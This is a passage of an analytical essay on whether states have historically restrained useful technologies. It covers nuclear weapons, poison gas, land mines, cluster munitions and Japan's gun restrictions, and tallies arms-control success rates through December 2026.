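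AI Impacts itself identifies the main weakness in all three cases. The benefits to society were enormous, but it isn't clear that anyone in a position to act could have collected them. Pfizer might have earned little extra from selling its vaccine two months earlier. For a large country acting alone, the net benefit of geoengineering is around $10 billion a year, a hundredth to a thousandth of the global figure. Korzekwa can't say whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion. Even $10 billion is a lot to forgo, but people often fail to provide things that benefit everyone a little and nobody in particular, even when they aren't exercising restraint.

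### Nuclear weapons

Governments can clearly see an advantage in having nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, when diplomats were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, forecasters expected 25 to 30 nuclear states within about twenty years. There are now nine: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The forecasts are an imperfect baseline because they alarmed governments into acting. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen's point that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

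Maas reports that states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If nine led to today's arsenals, 22 to 29 did not, or more than seven in ten. The total includes programmes that governments only considered, and some programmes stopped under duress. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, for example, which does not count as Iraqi restraint. Still, South Africa built bombs and then dismantled them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no restriction on a useful technology lasts.

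The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people, so nuclear weapons satisfy the weak version of the inductive claim. But no state has used one in war in the 81 years since. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using them. The strong version, which requires heavy and repeated abuse, fails for nuclear weapons unless building them and threatening to use them count as abuse.

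Those 81 years without a nuclear attack are weaker evidence about the future than they appear. Even if there had been an independent 1 percent chance of an attack each year, there would have been a 44 percent chance of none in 81 years. Countries also still have the weapons to carry one out. Army Technology, citing the Federation of American Scientists' figures for 2025, counts about 12,331 warheads, with more than 9,600 of them in active military stockpiles. That is down from around 70,000 during the Cold War, but the site forecasts that arsenals will grow over the coming decade.

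Formal limits on those arsenals have meanwhile disappeared. The New START treaty capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. Presidents Biden and Putin extended it for five years in 2021, but Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without legally binding limits for the first time in decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Putin had offered to keep to the central limits informally, but President Trump turned him down. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that within days of the treaty's expiry, the US Navy began loading more missiles onto some submarines than the treaty had allowed.

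On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

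The halt to nuclear testing has held up better. Countries had set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, more than half of them American. After the treaty, India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea tested until 2017, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. The treaty is still not in force, because nine states that must ratify it have not done so.

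This restraint is also under strain. The United States accuses China and Russia of secret, very small tests, which both deny. In February 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reported that an American official said the country was ready to conduct very small tests too. According to the Deep Cuts Commission, an arms control group, Putin has ordered his military to prepare options, but his spokesman says Russia will test only if the United States does. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that resuming tests would "erode decades of restraint" (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

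Restraint goes unnoticed partly because it is hard to verify. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) explains that the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban treaty works better than its negotiators expected but could miss a very small explosion. The network's data on the test that China allegedly carried out in June 2020 are inconclusive. Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force. As of October 2026, no state was openly violating the treaty.

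### Restraint, or just a bad idea?

The main objection is that people mostly gave up things that didn't work, cost too much or had a better substitute. Teller's bomb and the copper needles fit that description well. When Maas posted his essay online, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked for more discussion of whether its examples failed for cultural and historical reasons or for technical, economic and military ones. He singled out electric cars as a suspicious example.

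Maas wrote that electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Gietelink Oldenziel found this deeply implausible and thought batteries were a more likely reason. Their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. But this improvement explains the return of electric cars better than their decline, since buyers in 1905 were comparing them with the petrol cars of 1905.

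The cultural and technical explanations are also hard to separate. People thought of electric cars as women's cars partly because they suited short trips and needed no hand-cranking. *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021) describes a study that points to a third cause, the late development of the electricity grid. After adjusting prices for quality, the study found that early electric cars were competitive with petrol cars. They might have reached a market share of 68–79 percent if the grid had developed twenty years earlier.

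Electric cars were probably more viable than the sceptics think, but the example still does little to support Maas's argument. Buyers chose other cars, and nobody decided to hold electric ones back. If buyers' choices count as restraint, then so does every case in which a product lost to a competitor.

Maas answers the general objection better than this example does. He accepts that people dropped some technologies because they thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling. In "a few" cases, the reason seems to have been real concern about risks, treaty commitments, a country's reputation or public pressure. He also warns that when a state turns down an important technology because of its risks, people later tend to say that it was never viable, and that the state would have raced for it if it had been.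 If we treat abandonment as proof that a technology was useless, no case could ever count as evidence of restraint.

That is a fair point about method, but "a few" out of 160 is a small share. The cases need sorting by a test that doesn't rely on hindsight, such as whether somebody else made the same technology work.

Nuclear power does well on this test. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* argues that American construction stalled simply because reactors are too expensive, and notes that costs also rose in France, Canada and Japan. Yet the *Nature* article *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (2025) finds that China has halved its construction costs since 2000. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026) concludes from such differences between countries that the rise in American costs was a policy choice.

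The high cost may then be partly a result of restraint. AI Impacts suggests that builders normally learn to build more cheaply with each plant, so rules that stop construction also prevent that learning. But China also had standardised designs, domestic suppliers and steady government support, and a country that fails to provide these hasn't necessarily chosen restraint.

Nuclear-powered cruise missiles are a weaker example of restraint. Russia's test makes it harder to argue that the United States only gave up something impossible, but it also means that not every country held back. Any search for such examples runs into this problem, because the best proof that an abandoned technology would have worked is that someone else built it, and then the restraint wasn't universal. Where nobody built it, as with Teller's bomb, people can still argue that there was nothing to resist.

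## The case that only weapons of little use are given up

A defender of the inductive claim can generalize the objection about Teller's bomb and argue that states give up only the weapons they don't need. The defender can then accept every case of restraint on Maas's list and still expect people to abuse the next powerful technology, because no state on the list gave up anything that would have won it a war. This rule especially helps the no-restraint version of the claim, which is only about *useful* technologies. If states renounce only useless weapons, no treaty can count against that version.

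The argument that states give up only weapons of little use dates back at least to 1928, when M. W. Royse wrote a study of aerial bombing. The Hague peace conference of 1899, he observed, had banned expanding bullets and the dropping of explosives from balloons, but not shrapnel, mines or torpedoes. He concluded that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, wrote in 1977 that when a weapon has proved effective, the law has usually given way. Crootof (2015) quotes both men in *The Killer Robots Are Here* and thinks they are roughly right, with some exceptions, mainly poison gas.

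### What makes states accept a ban

Sean Watts, a law professor and US Army Reserve lawyer, went through attempts to restrict weapons from poison and the crossbow to cluster bombs. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, proposed six criteria for telling which weapons states will agree to restrict:

- *Effectiveness.* States refuse to give up a weapon that reaches enemies nothing else can reach, or one that can win a war. Portable incendiary weapons can get at soldiers inside fortifications, and armies may still lawfully use them on soldiers despite long campaigns for a ban.
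- *Novelty.* The record is mixed. States accepted early limits on gas and germs but resisted them on submarines and nuclear weapons.
- *Deployment.* Once armies own a weapon in large numbers, a ban takes decades of persistence, as it did with landmines.
- *Medical compatibility.* Field hospitals know how to treat bullet wounds, and bullets have mostly escaped restriction. States readily banned weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays.
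- *Disruptiveness.* Powerful states try to suppress weapons that threaten their position, and they nearly always fail. A medieval Church council failed in the same way with the crossbow.
- *Notoriety.* Public disgust helps, whether it is instinctive or the work of a campaign.

Crootof looked only at outright bans and found eight things that seem to help a ban succeed. Three concern the weapon: it causes needless suffering, its users can't confine its effects to military targets, or it doesn't work very well. A fourth is that armies have another way to do the same job. The other four are a clear and narrow prohibition, an earlier rule to build on, public concern, and commitment from enough states, including the ones that make the weapon.

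Scharre and Lamberth read both Watts and Crootof as ranking effectiveness first. That is a fair reading of Watts, who says effectiveness may be the most important factor. Crootof says she isn't weighing her eight factors against each other, and she calls state commitment the best indicator of success. But commitment is very close to what we want to explain. She also finds that most failed bans targeted weapons that were extremely effective and could do something no other weapon could, so in practice her view is close to Watts's.

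Scharre and Lamberth separate whether states want a restriction from whether they could make it work. The first, which they call *desirability*, depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horror, which includes the suffering it causes, the danger to civilians and the threat to political stability. They give military value the most weight. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states keep them for the advantage they give.

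*Feasibility* depends on four things. The line between what is allowed and what isn't has to be clear, and armies have to be able to keep to it in practice, which submarine crews could not. States also need *verification*, some way to tell whether the others are complying. Finally, a restriction is more feasible when fewer states have to agree to it. The United States and the Soviet Union could manage very complicated missile treaties partly because only two states were involved.

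Scharre and Lamberth accept that most successful bans cover weapons of modest value, but they think the general rule is too simple. Like Crootof, they point to gas. The mere threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot straight. They argue that far more states would use gas if military value were all that mattered.

"Useful" is ambiguous here, because a weapon can help each army that uses it and still leave both worse off when both use it. Suppose an army gains 3 points by using gas and loses 5 when the enemy uses it. Each army then does better by using gas, whatever the enemy does, but if both use it, each ends up 2 points worse off than if neither had. Both governments therefore have a good reason to want gas gone, although it is useful to each of them, and both also have a reason to cheat. Royse's rule does not account for weapons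 of this kind, and the history of gas is largely a test of whether gas is one of them.

### Gas before and during the First World War

At The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. This was a *preemptive ban*, a ban agreed before the technology was widely used. Few armies had such shells, so by Watts's deployment criterion they were easier to give up. The United States didn't join because it didn't know what gas could do or whether it might need such weapons.

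The ban covered only projectiles, and it did not stop armies from experimenting with gas. France tried tear-gas grenades in August 1914, weeks into the war. French police had used them to catch bank robbers, but in open fields the gas drifted away. In October Germany fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant at British troops, with no effect. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians, but the gas liquefied in the cold.

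On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops, and the rest fled. Germany failed to exploit the gap in the line, partly because its own men were reluctant to walk into the cloud. When Britain and France protested, Germany answered that the 1899 Hague declaration covered projectiles and it had used canisters. That was true of Ypres, but Germany had already fired gas shells twice.

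Britain retaliated with chlorine at Loos a few months later, and some of it blew back over British soldiers. Soon both sides were firing gas from artillery and no longer pretended to observe the 1899 rule. Watts gives estimates of 66 million gas shells and more than a million soldiers affected by the end of the war. But gas killed only about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead. Even if shells had caused all of those deaths, that would be more than 700 shells per death.

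Those figures support the argument that gas was useless, but nobody had them in 1915. Scharre and Lamberth point out that governments had expected a short war, were desperate to break the stalemate, and thought gas might do it. Germany also feared that France would get gas weapons first. American newspapers had reported a French poison-gas shell, which turned out not to exist.

### Why the armies of 1939–45 kept their gas in store

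The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, without the earlier loophole about projectiles, but it did not ban making or storing gas. Many states ratified it with conditions. France, for example, declared that the Protocol bound it only towards other parties, and would stop binding it towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules. Between states with such conditions, the Protocol was in effect a promise not to use gas first.

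Two states soon used gas against much weaker opponents. Italy used it in Ethiopia, in the war that began in 1935, and Japan used it in China, which had no chemical weapons. Scharre and Lamberth describe the amounts used in China as small, but according to a history Watts cites, repeated Japanese gas shelling caused large-scale casualties among soldiers and civilians.

The main European enemies did not use gas on each other in any significant way during the Second World War. There were a few isolated incidents in Poland, possibly accidental or unauthorised. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, and Germany had also developed nerve agents. These governments kept their gas in depots even while they burned each other's cities. Watts calls this forbearance "surprising and still-unexplained".

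Scharre and Lamberth's explanation has two parts, and the first supports Royse. By 1939 every general staff knew from experience that gas would not decide a battle between prepared armies. The second part is reciprocity, since using gas would bring gas in return and everyone would suffer more for no lasting gain.

British planners saw a narrow use for gas, and only in an emergency bad enough to make German retaliation worth risking. If Germany invaded, they planned to gas ports that the Germans had captured, where dockworkers would have no protection. They did not intend to gas the troops on the beaches, because they thought explosive bombs would work better. The United States similarly considered gas for its planned invasion of Japan. Neither invasion took place, so nobody knows whether either country would have used gas.

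### After 1945

Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s. In the 1980s Iraq used them against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish towns. Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used them extensively in the Iran-Iraq War, but Meselson mentions only the Iranian and Kurdish victims. He also lists Vietnam among the exceptions to the disuse of chemical weapons since 1918. Reports that communist forces had used fungal toxins in Laos and Cambodia turned out to be wrong.

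The Iran-Iraq War pushed governments towards a stronger treaty, and the end of the Cold War made inspections acceptable to both superpowers. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans developing, making, storing and transferring chemical weapons as well as using them. It also removes the old exception that let states respond to a chemical attack with chemical weapons.

Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must declare their chemical weapons and the plants that made them. OPCW inspectors check the declarations on site, keep returning until the weapons are gone, and verify their destruction. Members must also declare civilian factories that make more than set amounts of certain chemicals. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, whether the site is declared or not. In the first three years, inspectors made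 nearly 700 visits to declared sites, including stores in four countries that held 8.4 million munitions and containers. By 2022, members had destroyed 99 percent of the chemical weapons they had declared.

The word "declared" is an important qualifier. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, after a chemical attack that year drew overwhelming condemnation, but its government went on using gas. Al-Bab (2020) quotes the first report of the OPCW team set up to identify culprits, which found that in March 2017 a Syrian helicopter dropped chlorine on a hospital in Ltamenah and a Syrian jet dropped a bomb containing sarin, a nerve agent, nearby five days later. The government used sarin again the following month in Khan Shaykhun, and chlorine in Douma in April 2018, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. The United States responded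 to both of these later attacks with air strikes. Syria denied using chemical weapons. An earlier inquiry by the OPCW and the United Nations also blamed ISIS militants for using mustard gas, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

The investigators are still working through the backlog. In January 2026 the team published its fifth report, on an attack in Kafr Zeita in October 2016. According to *Syria* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a military helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder, injuring 35 people it could name and affecting dozens more. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in 2024, the new authorities let the inspectors back in, and the OPCW (2026) resumed its fact-finding in Syria in November 2025. Another cache of chemical weapons has been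 found since then. Arms Control Today notes that the OPCW has never been able to confirm the declaration Assad's government submitted.

In Ukraine the chemical is mostly CS, a tear gas. Police may use it on rioters, but the Convention forbids armies to use it as a weapon. In November 2024 the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had separately found CS in a grenade from a Ukrainian trench and in the soil beside it. It confirmed CS from the front line again in February and June 2025. The OPCW did not say who was responsible, as The Moscow Times (2025) reported after the second finding, and each side accuses the other.

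The first investigation to link CS, a tear gas, to the Russian military came out in November 2026. Ukraine conducted it with help from the OPCW, using a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a tear-gas grenade dropping onto Ukrainian troops, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Ukraine counts about 14,000 such incidents, and soldiers needed medical attention in 3,000 of them. The OPCW said Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, and 35 countries and the EU welcomed the report. Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, but Russia denies it.

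If Ukraine's count is even roughly right, a major power that belongs to the Convention has been breaking it routinely for years, mostly with a chemical that seldom kills. That is a serious breach, but far less deadly than the gas attacks at Ypres in the First World War.

### Fear of a reply in kind

The record of who has gassed whom gives the explanation from reciprocity some support.

| War | Who used gas | Could the other side reply with gas? |
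|---|---|---|
| First World War | Both sides | Yes, within months |
| Ethiopia, from 1935 | Italy | No |
| China, from 1937 | Japan | No |
| Yemen, 1960s | Egypt | No |
| Iran-Iraq War, 1980s | Iraq, and on some accounts Iran | Disputed |
| Syria, from 2013 | The government and ISIS | Mostly no |
| Ukraine | Russia, according to Ukraine | Yes, with tear gas |

The First World War is the clearest exception. Germany was fighting industrial countries that could also make chlorine, and they did so within months. Fear of the other side's gas seems to have encouraged Germany to use it first. The prospect of retaliation deters a government only if it expects to still be fighting when the retaliation comes, and in 1915 Germany hoped for a breakthrough. Ukraine is another exception if its investigators are right, since tear gas is easy to obtain. The Iran-Iraq War is also an exception if both sides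 used gas, because retaliation would have failed to restore restraint.

The table also leaves out every war in which nobody used gas. Watts cites a count of only six twentieth-century conflicts, out of hundreds, in which anyone used chemical weapons. In many of the others the armies had no gas, so their not using it doesn't show restraint. But states with large stocks also fought plenty of opponents who could not have retaliated in kind. If fear of retaliation were all that held these states back, we would expect them to have gassed weak opponents far more often.

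Another problem is that people who can't reply with gas usually don't have gas masks either. Royse could therefore explain most of the table without reciprocity, by saying that armies use gas where it works. Syria fits that explanation slightly less well, because gas was useful to Assad for frightening civilians, not for beating an army. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, or SNHR (2026), reports the OPCW team's assessment that chlorine had limited direct military effect and that the government used it to intimidate people and impose control.

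### Taboo

The political scientist Richard Price, whose work both Watts and Crootof draw on, attributes restraint to a taboo, under which using gas came to be something a civilised state does not do. He traces the taboo to much older prohibitions on poison. He also thinks it mattered that the 1899 declaration banned gas shells outright. A ban only on their use against civilians might have made them respectable against soldiers. Watts agrees that gas and poison arouse similar feelings. He quotes a soldier who, in a memoir, called gas "mean and treacherous" and wrote that people overestimated its effect on the body compared with its effect on the mind.

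A taboo can explain several things that reciprocity can't. It would explain why strong states have rarely gassed weak ones, and why those accused of it deny it even when they have little to fear from their victims. It would also explain the odd rule that a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy but not use CS tear gas on him, a distinction that isn't based on how much harm each does.

However, a taboo doesn't explain the First World War well. Watts adopts Price's reading that both sides held off for a considerable time because of the 1899 ban. That is true of lethal gas, which took almost nine months to appear, but France was throwing tear-gas grenades within weeks of the war's start. After Ypres, neither the ban nor the ancient horror of poison stopped anyone from using gas.

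Disgust does not easily explain the limited use of gas in the Second World War either. States had reserved the right to retaliate with gas, stockpiled thousands of tons of it and drawn up plans to use it. The German government murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust, so it is hard to believe that revulsion kept it from using gas on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation is a much better explanation. In Syria, a taboo that most of the world shared did not stop a government fighting for its survival from using chemical weapons.

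Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the two explanations work better in sequence than either does alone. The great powers kept gas off the battlefields of the Second World War out of fear and because they expected little from it. Afterwards, people reasoned that if the great powers had not used gas even then, perhaps civilised countries did not use it. On this account, the taboo came partly from earlier restraint that had other causes. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco also credits the Convention's institutions, though Syria's flawed initial declaration shows how much inspectors depend on what a government chooses to tell them.

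### Can anything count against the rule?

Watts and Crootof published in the same year and drew on much the same history, but they disagreed about whether chemical weapons were useful. Watts wrote that these weapons never seemed to offer enough military advantage to count as effective, while Crootof wrote that they "have proven their utility in many situations". For Watts, then, the ban on gas confirms the rule that only weapons of little use are given up, but for Crootof it is an exception.

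Because a weapon's usefulness is so open to dispute, it is easy to make the mistake Maas warned about and treat a ban as proof that the weapon was useless. Watts comes close to this with poison. By his disruptiveness criterion, states should have resisted a ban on poison because it was so good at removing kings and generals, but they accepted one. He suggests that poison may have been disruptive politically but not militarily. That might be true, but he draws the distinction only after his criterion has led to the wrong prediction. He also concedes that a weapon can score high on some criteria and low on others, so that "some balancing is required". With six criteria and no fixed weights, it is hard to think of an outcome that would contradict the theory.

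We can judge a weapon's usefulness without hindsight by looking at war plans. Stockpiles are weaker evidence, since a state may store gas only to deter others from using it. Judged by war plans, the rule explains quite well why armies used gas in the First World War but mostly not in the Second. In 1915 generals thought gas might win the war, but by 1939 they had learned that it wouldn't.

The same evidence counts against the strict form of the rule, that states give up *only* useless weapons. British planners in the Second World War had identified a target against which they expected gas to work, but they treated gas as a last resort because of the consequences of using it. Like the weapon in the 3-and-5-point example, gas had some value but larger drawbacks. A government can have good reasons to give up such a weapon, and the rest of the world is better off when it does.

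One can still argue, more modestly, that states don't give up a weapon that gives them a decisive advantage and has no substitute. Gas is not a counterexample, because hardly anyone after 1918 thought it was decisive. South Africa's dismantled nuclear bombs might be one, but a defender of the rule could reply that South Africa had nobody to use them on. That reply again depends on judging a weapon's usefulness after it has been given up.

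The rule is more valuable when it is used to make predictions. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his criteria in advance to weapons that choose their own targets. He found evidence both for and against a ban succeeding, but thought states were unlikely to agree to a meaningful one in the immediate future, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. One merit of this forecast is that it could have turned out wrong. Watts also treats uncertainty about a weapon's value as a reason for states to keep it. Uncertainty about the value of gas shells kept the United States out of the 1899 ban on them, but most of the other states at The Hague signed.

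## How often attempts at restraint have held

The argument so far has depended on which cases people choose, whether gas and submarines or South Africa's bombs. A count is harder to bias, as long as whoever compiled the list wasn't trying to prove a point. The best available list is a table at the back of Scharre and Lamberth's study, which runs from ancient Hindu rules on poisoned arrows to the 2008 cluster munitions treaty. They wanted to know why some restrictions work and others don't, so they had reason to include both.

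### What the table counts

Each row lists a weapon, an attempt to restrict it, and a short verdict on whether the attempt succeeded. The attempt can be a treaty, a royal order or an unspoken understanding. One row, for example, covers saw-backed bayonets, which Germany withdrew during the First World War without any signed agreement, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing men they caught with them.

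Scharre and Lamberth count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, even if compliance was imperfect. They set no minimum duration. The verdicts are their own judgements, expressed in phrases rather than scores, so anyone who wants a percentage must first sort the phrases into categories.

| Verdict | Rows | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, with no failure noted | Firearms in Tokugawa Japan; poisoned bullets (1675); expanding bullets; poison (1899 and 1907); saw-backed bayonets; weapons in Antarctica; weapons on the moon; weapons of mass destruction in space; nuclear weapons on the seabed; nuclear-free zones; environmental modification; neutron bombs; fragments that X-rays can't detect; US–Soviet and US–Russian limits on nuclear arsenals; blinding lasers | 15 |
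| Successful, with exceptions or limits | Gas and germs (1925); nuclear tests; spread of nuclear weapons; biological weapons (1972); anti-satellite weapons; exports for chemical and biological weapons; chemical weapons (1993); land mines (1997); cluster munitions | 9 |
| Mixed | Small exploding projectiles (1868); weapons causing superfluous injury; incendiary weapons; missile exports; conventional arms exports | 5 |
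| Short-lived or later collapsed | Firearms under Henry VIII; explosives dropped from balloons; size of navies; missile defences; intermediate-range missiles; conventional forces in Europe | 6 |
| Failed | Crossbows; gas shells (1899); bombing of undefended cities; submarines (proposed ban); submarines (rules on use); land mines (1980) | 6 |
| Unknown | Three ancient Hindu rules | 3 |

That makes 44 rows, 41 of them with a known outcome. Counting the first two groups as successes gives 24 out of 41, or 59 percent. Including the mixed cases raises the count to 29, or 71 percent, while counting only the first group lowers it to 15, or 37 percent.

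A few cases could be classified differently. Armies routinely break the letter of the 1868 ban on small exploding projectiles, since grenades and tracer rounds often weigh less than its limit of 400 grams. But they have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside a person, which the ban was meant to prevent. Counting the ban as a success would raise the success rate by about two percentage points, far less than the gap between the lenient and strict rules.

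The verdicts date from October 2022, and at least three of them now look too generous. The row on American and Russian nuclear arsenals should now be listed as a collapse, because New START, the last treaty in that series, expired in February 2026. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The other two rows, on land mines and cluster munitions, take more explaining.

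### Land mines and cluster munitions

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it, whether a soldier during the war or a farmer twenty years later. In 1980, states agreed on rules for using mines, but the rules failed. Talks in the 1990s produced only modest new limits because every state had to agree, including the heaviest users.

Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa in October 1996 by inviting governments to return fourteen months later and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. In December 1997, 122 of them did. Members of the treaty may not use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten (Landmine Monitor, 2025).

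The mine ban's drafters put exceptions in its definitions, so it is a less clear and simple line than it appears, and Schelling's idea of a focal point fits it less well. Mines designed to be set off only by a vehicle remain legal, even with a device attached that will kill a person who tampers with them.

The treaty still had a large effect. According to Landmine Monitor, the annual survey by the campaigners who pushed for the ban, 94 members have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines and still hold some. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States still complied with much of the treaty. It produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them only in one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until 2024.

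Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put the treaty under real pressure for the first time. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine, which is a member of the treaty. In June 2022 Human Rights Watch knew of no credible information that Ukrainian forces had broken it, as Scharre and Lamberth note. The United States announced two shipments of mines to Ukraine at the end of 2024, and by 2025 there were growing signs that Ukrainian forces had broken the treaty. In July 2025 Ukraine declared it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension and doesn't let a country withdraw while it is at war. The other members rejected the move. The latest edition of the campaigners' survey found that Ukraine had been using the mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

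Five other members left altogether. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed their notices on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last in February 2026. Finland's Foreign Ministry said leaving would let Finland start planning to bring mines back into its defences, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland all intend to manufacture them. In December 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, dropped the geographic limits that the Biden administration had put on American use of mines.

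The treaty still has 162 members, so only about 3 percent have left. But most members face no threat of invasion and give up little by staying. Of the six NATO countries that share a land border with Russia, only Norway is still in the treaty. This fits Royse's view that the more effective a weapon is, the less states restrict it. Scharre and Lamberth had already written in 2022 that many countries may have felt in the 1990s that they were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway.

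The record on cluster munitions is similar, except that countries in the treaty have followed its rules more closely and countries outside it have heeded them less. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area. Many of the bomblets fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. The 2008 treaty bans making, stockpiling, transferring and using cluster munitions, but its definition again contains exceptions. Australia, for instance, made sure it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank bomblets.

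According to DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation, 42 members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million bomblets. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since states adopted the treaty. Lithuania became the first country to leave in March 2025, but Vanuatu joined that September, bringing the number of full members back to 112.

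Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Thailand and Myanmar, none of which has joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*.

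Crootof thinks it would be hard to call a weapons ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out, even if every state that signed it obeys. That seems too harsh for the land mine ban, since tens of millions of mines are gone and the ban influenced American policy for years. It is closer to the truth for cluster munitions. Both treaties are probably best classified as "mixed" now. With those two reclassifications and the end of New START, the rates are as follows.

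| Rule for counting a success | Verdicts of 2022 | Updated to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: includes mixed cases | 29 of 41 (71%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |
| Middle: successful, exceptions allowed | 24 of 41 (59%) | 21 of 41 (51%) |
| Strict: successful, no failure noted | 15 of 41 (37%) | 14 of 41 (34%) |

So by the middle rule about half of the recorded attempts have held.

### Guns in Japan, and how long is long enough

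The Japanese restriction on firearms is perhaps the strangest success in the table. Guns reached Japan in the mid-1500s, and its armies adopted them quickly. Tens of thousands of soldiers carried them in the invasion of Korea in 1592. Then Tokugawa Ieyasu ended the country's civil wars and in 1603 founded a line of military rulers, the shoguns, who governed for more than 250 years.

Scharre and Lamberth, relying on Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun*, explain that the shoguns never formally outlawed firearms. In 1607 the government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city and took control of their orders, approving almost none except its own. Two years later it put the gunsmiths on a salary whether they made guns or not, and some took up sword-making. Output settled at a few dozen large guns in even years and 250 to 300 small ones in odd years. At that pace, a century's production of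 small guns would have armed about 3 percent of Japan's half a million samurai.

Japan's policy of restricting guns would have looked like a complete success in 1650 or 1800. In 1853 an American naval squadron sailed into Tokyo Bay with 64-pounder guns. The Japanese coastal cannon were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds. The shogunate fell in 1867, the new government rearmed quickly, and by the end of the century Japan was a match for the European powers.

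Japan's policy of restricting guns lasted about 250 years and ended with the first serious foreign threat. Until then Japan had weak neighbours and, apart from one rebellion in 1637, no large internal enemy, so it had hardly any battles in which guns would have been useful. Henry VIII of England tried something similar in 1523, when he barred anyone with an income below £100 a year from owning a gun. In 1543 he went to war with France and opened gun ownership to every male aged 16 or over. The Japanese policy may have outlasted the English one more because Japan went longer without a dangerous enemy than because it was more committed to restraint.

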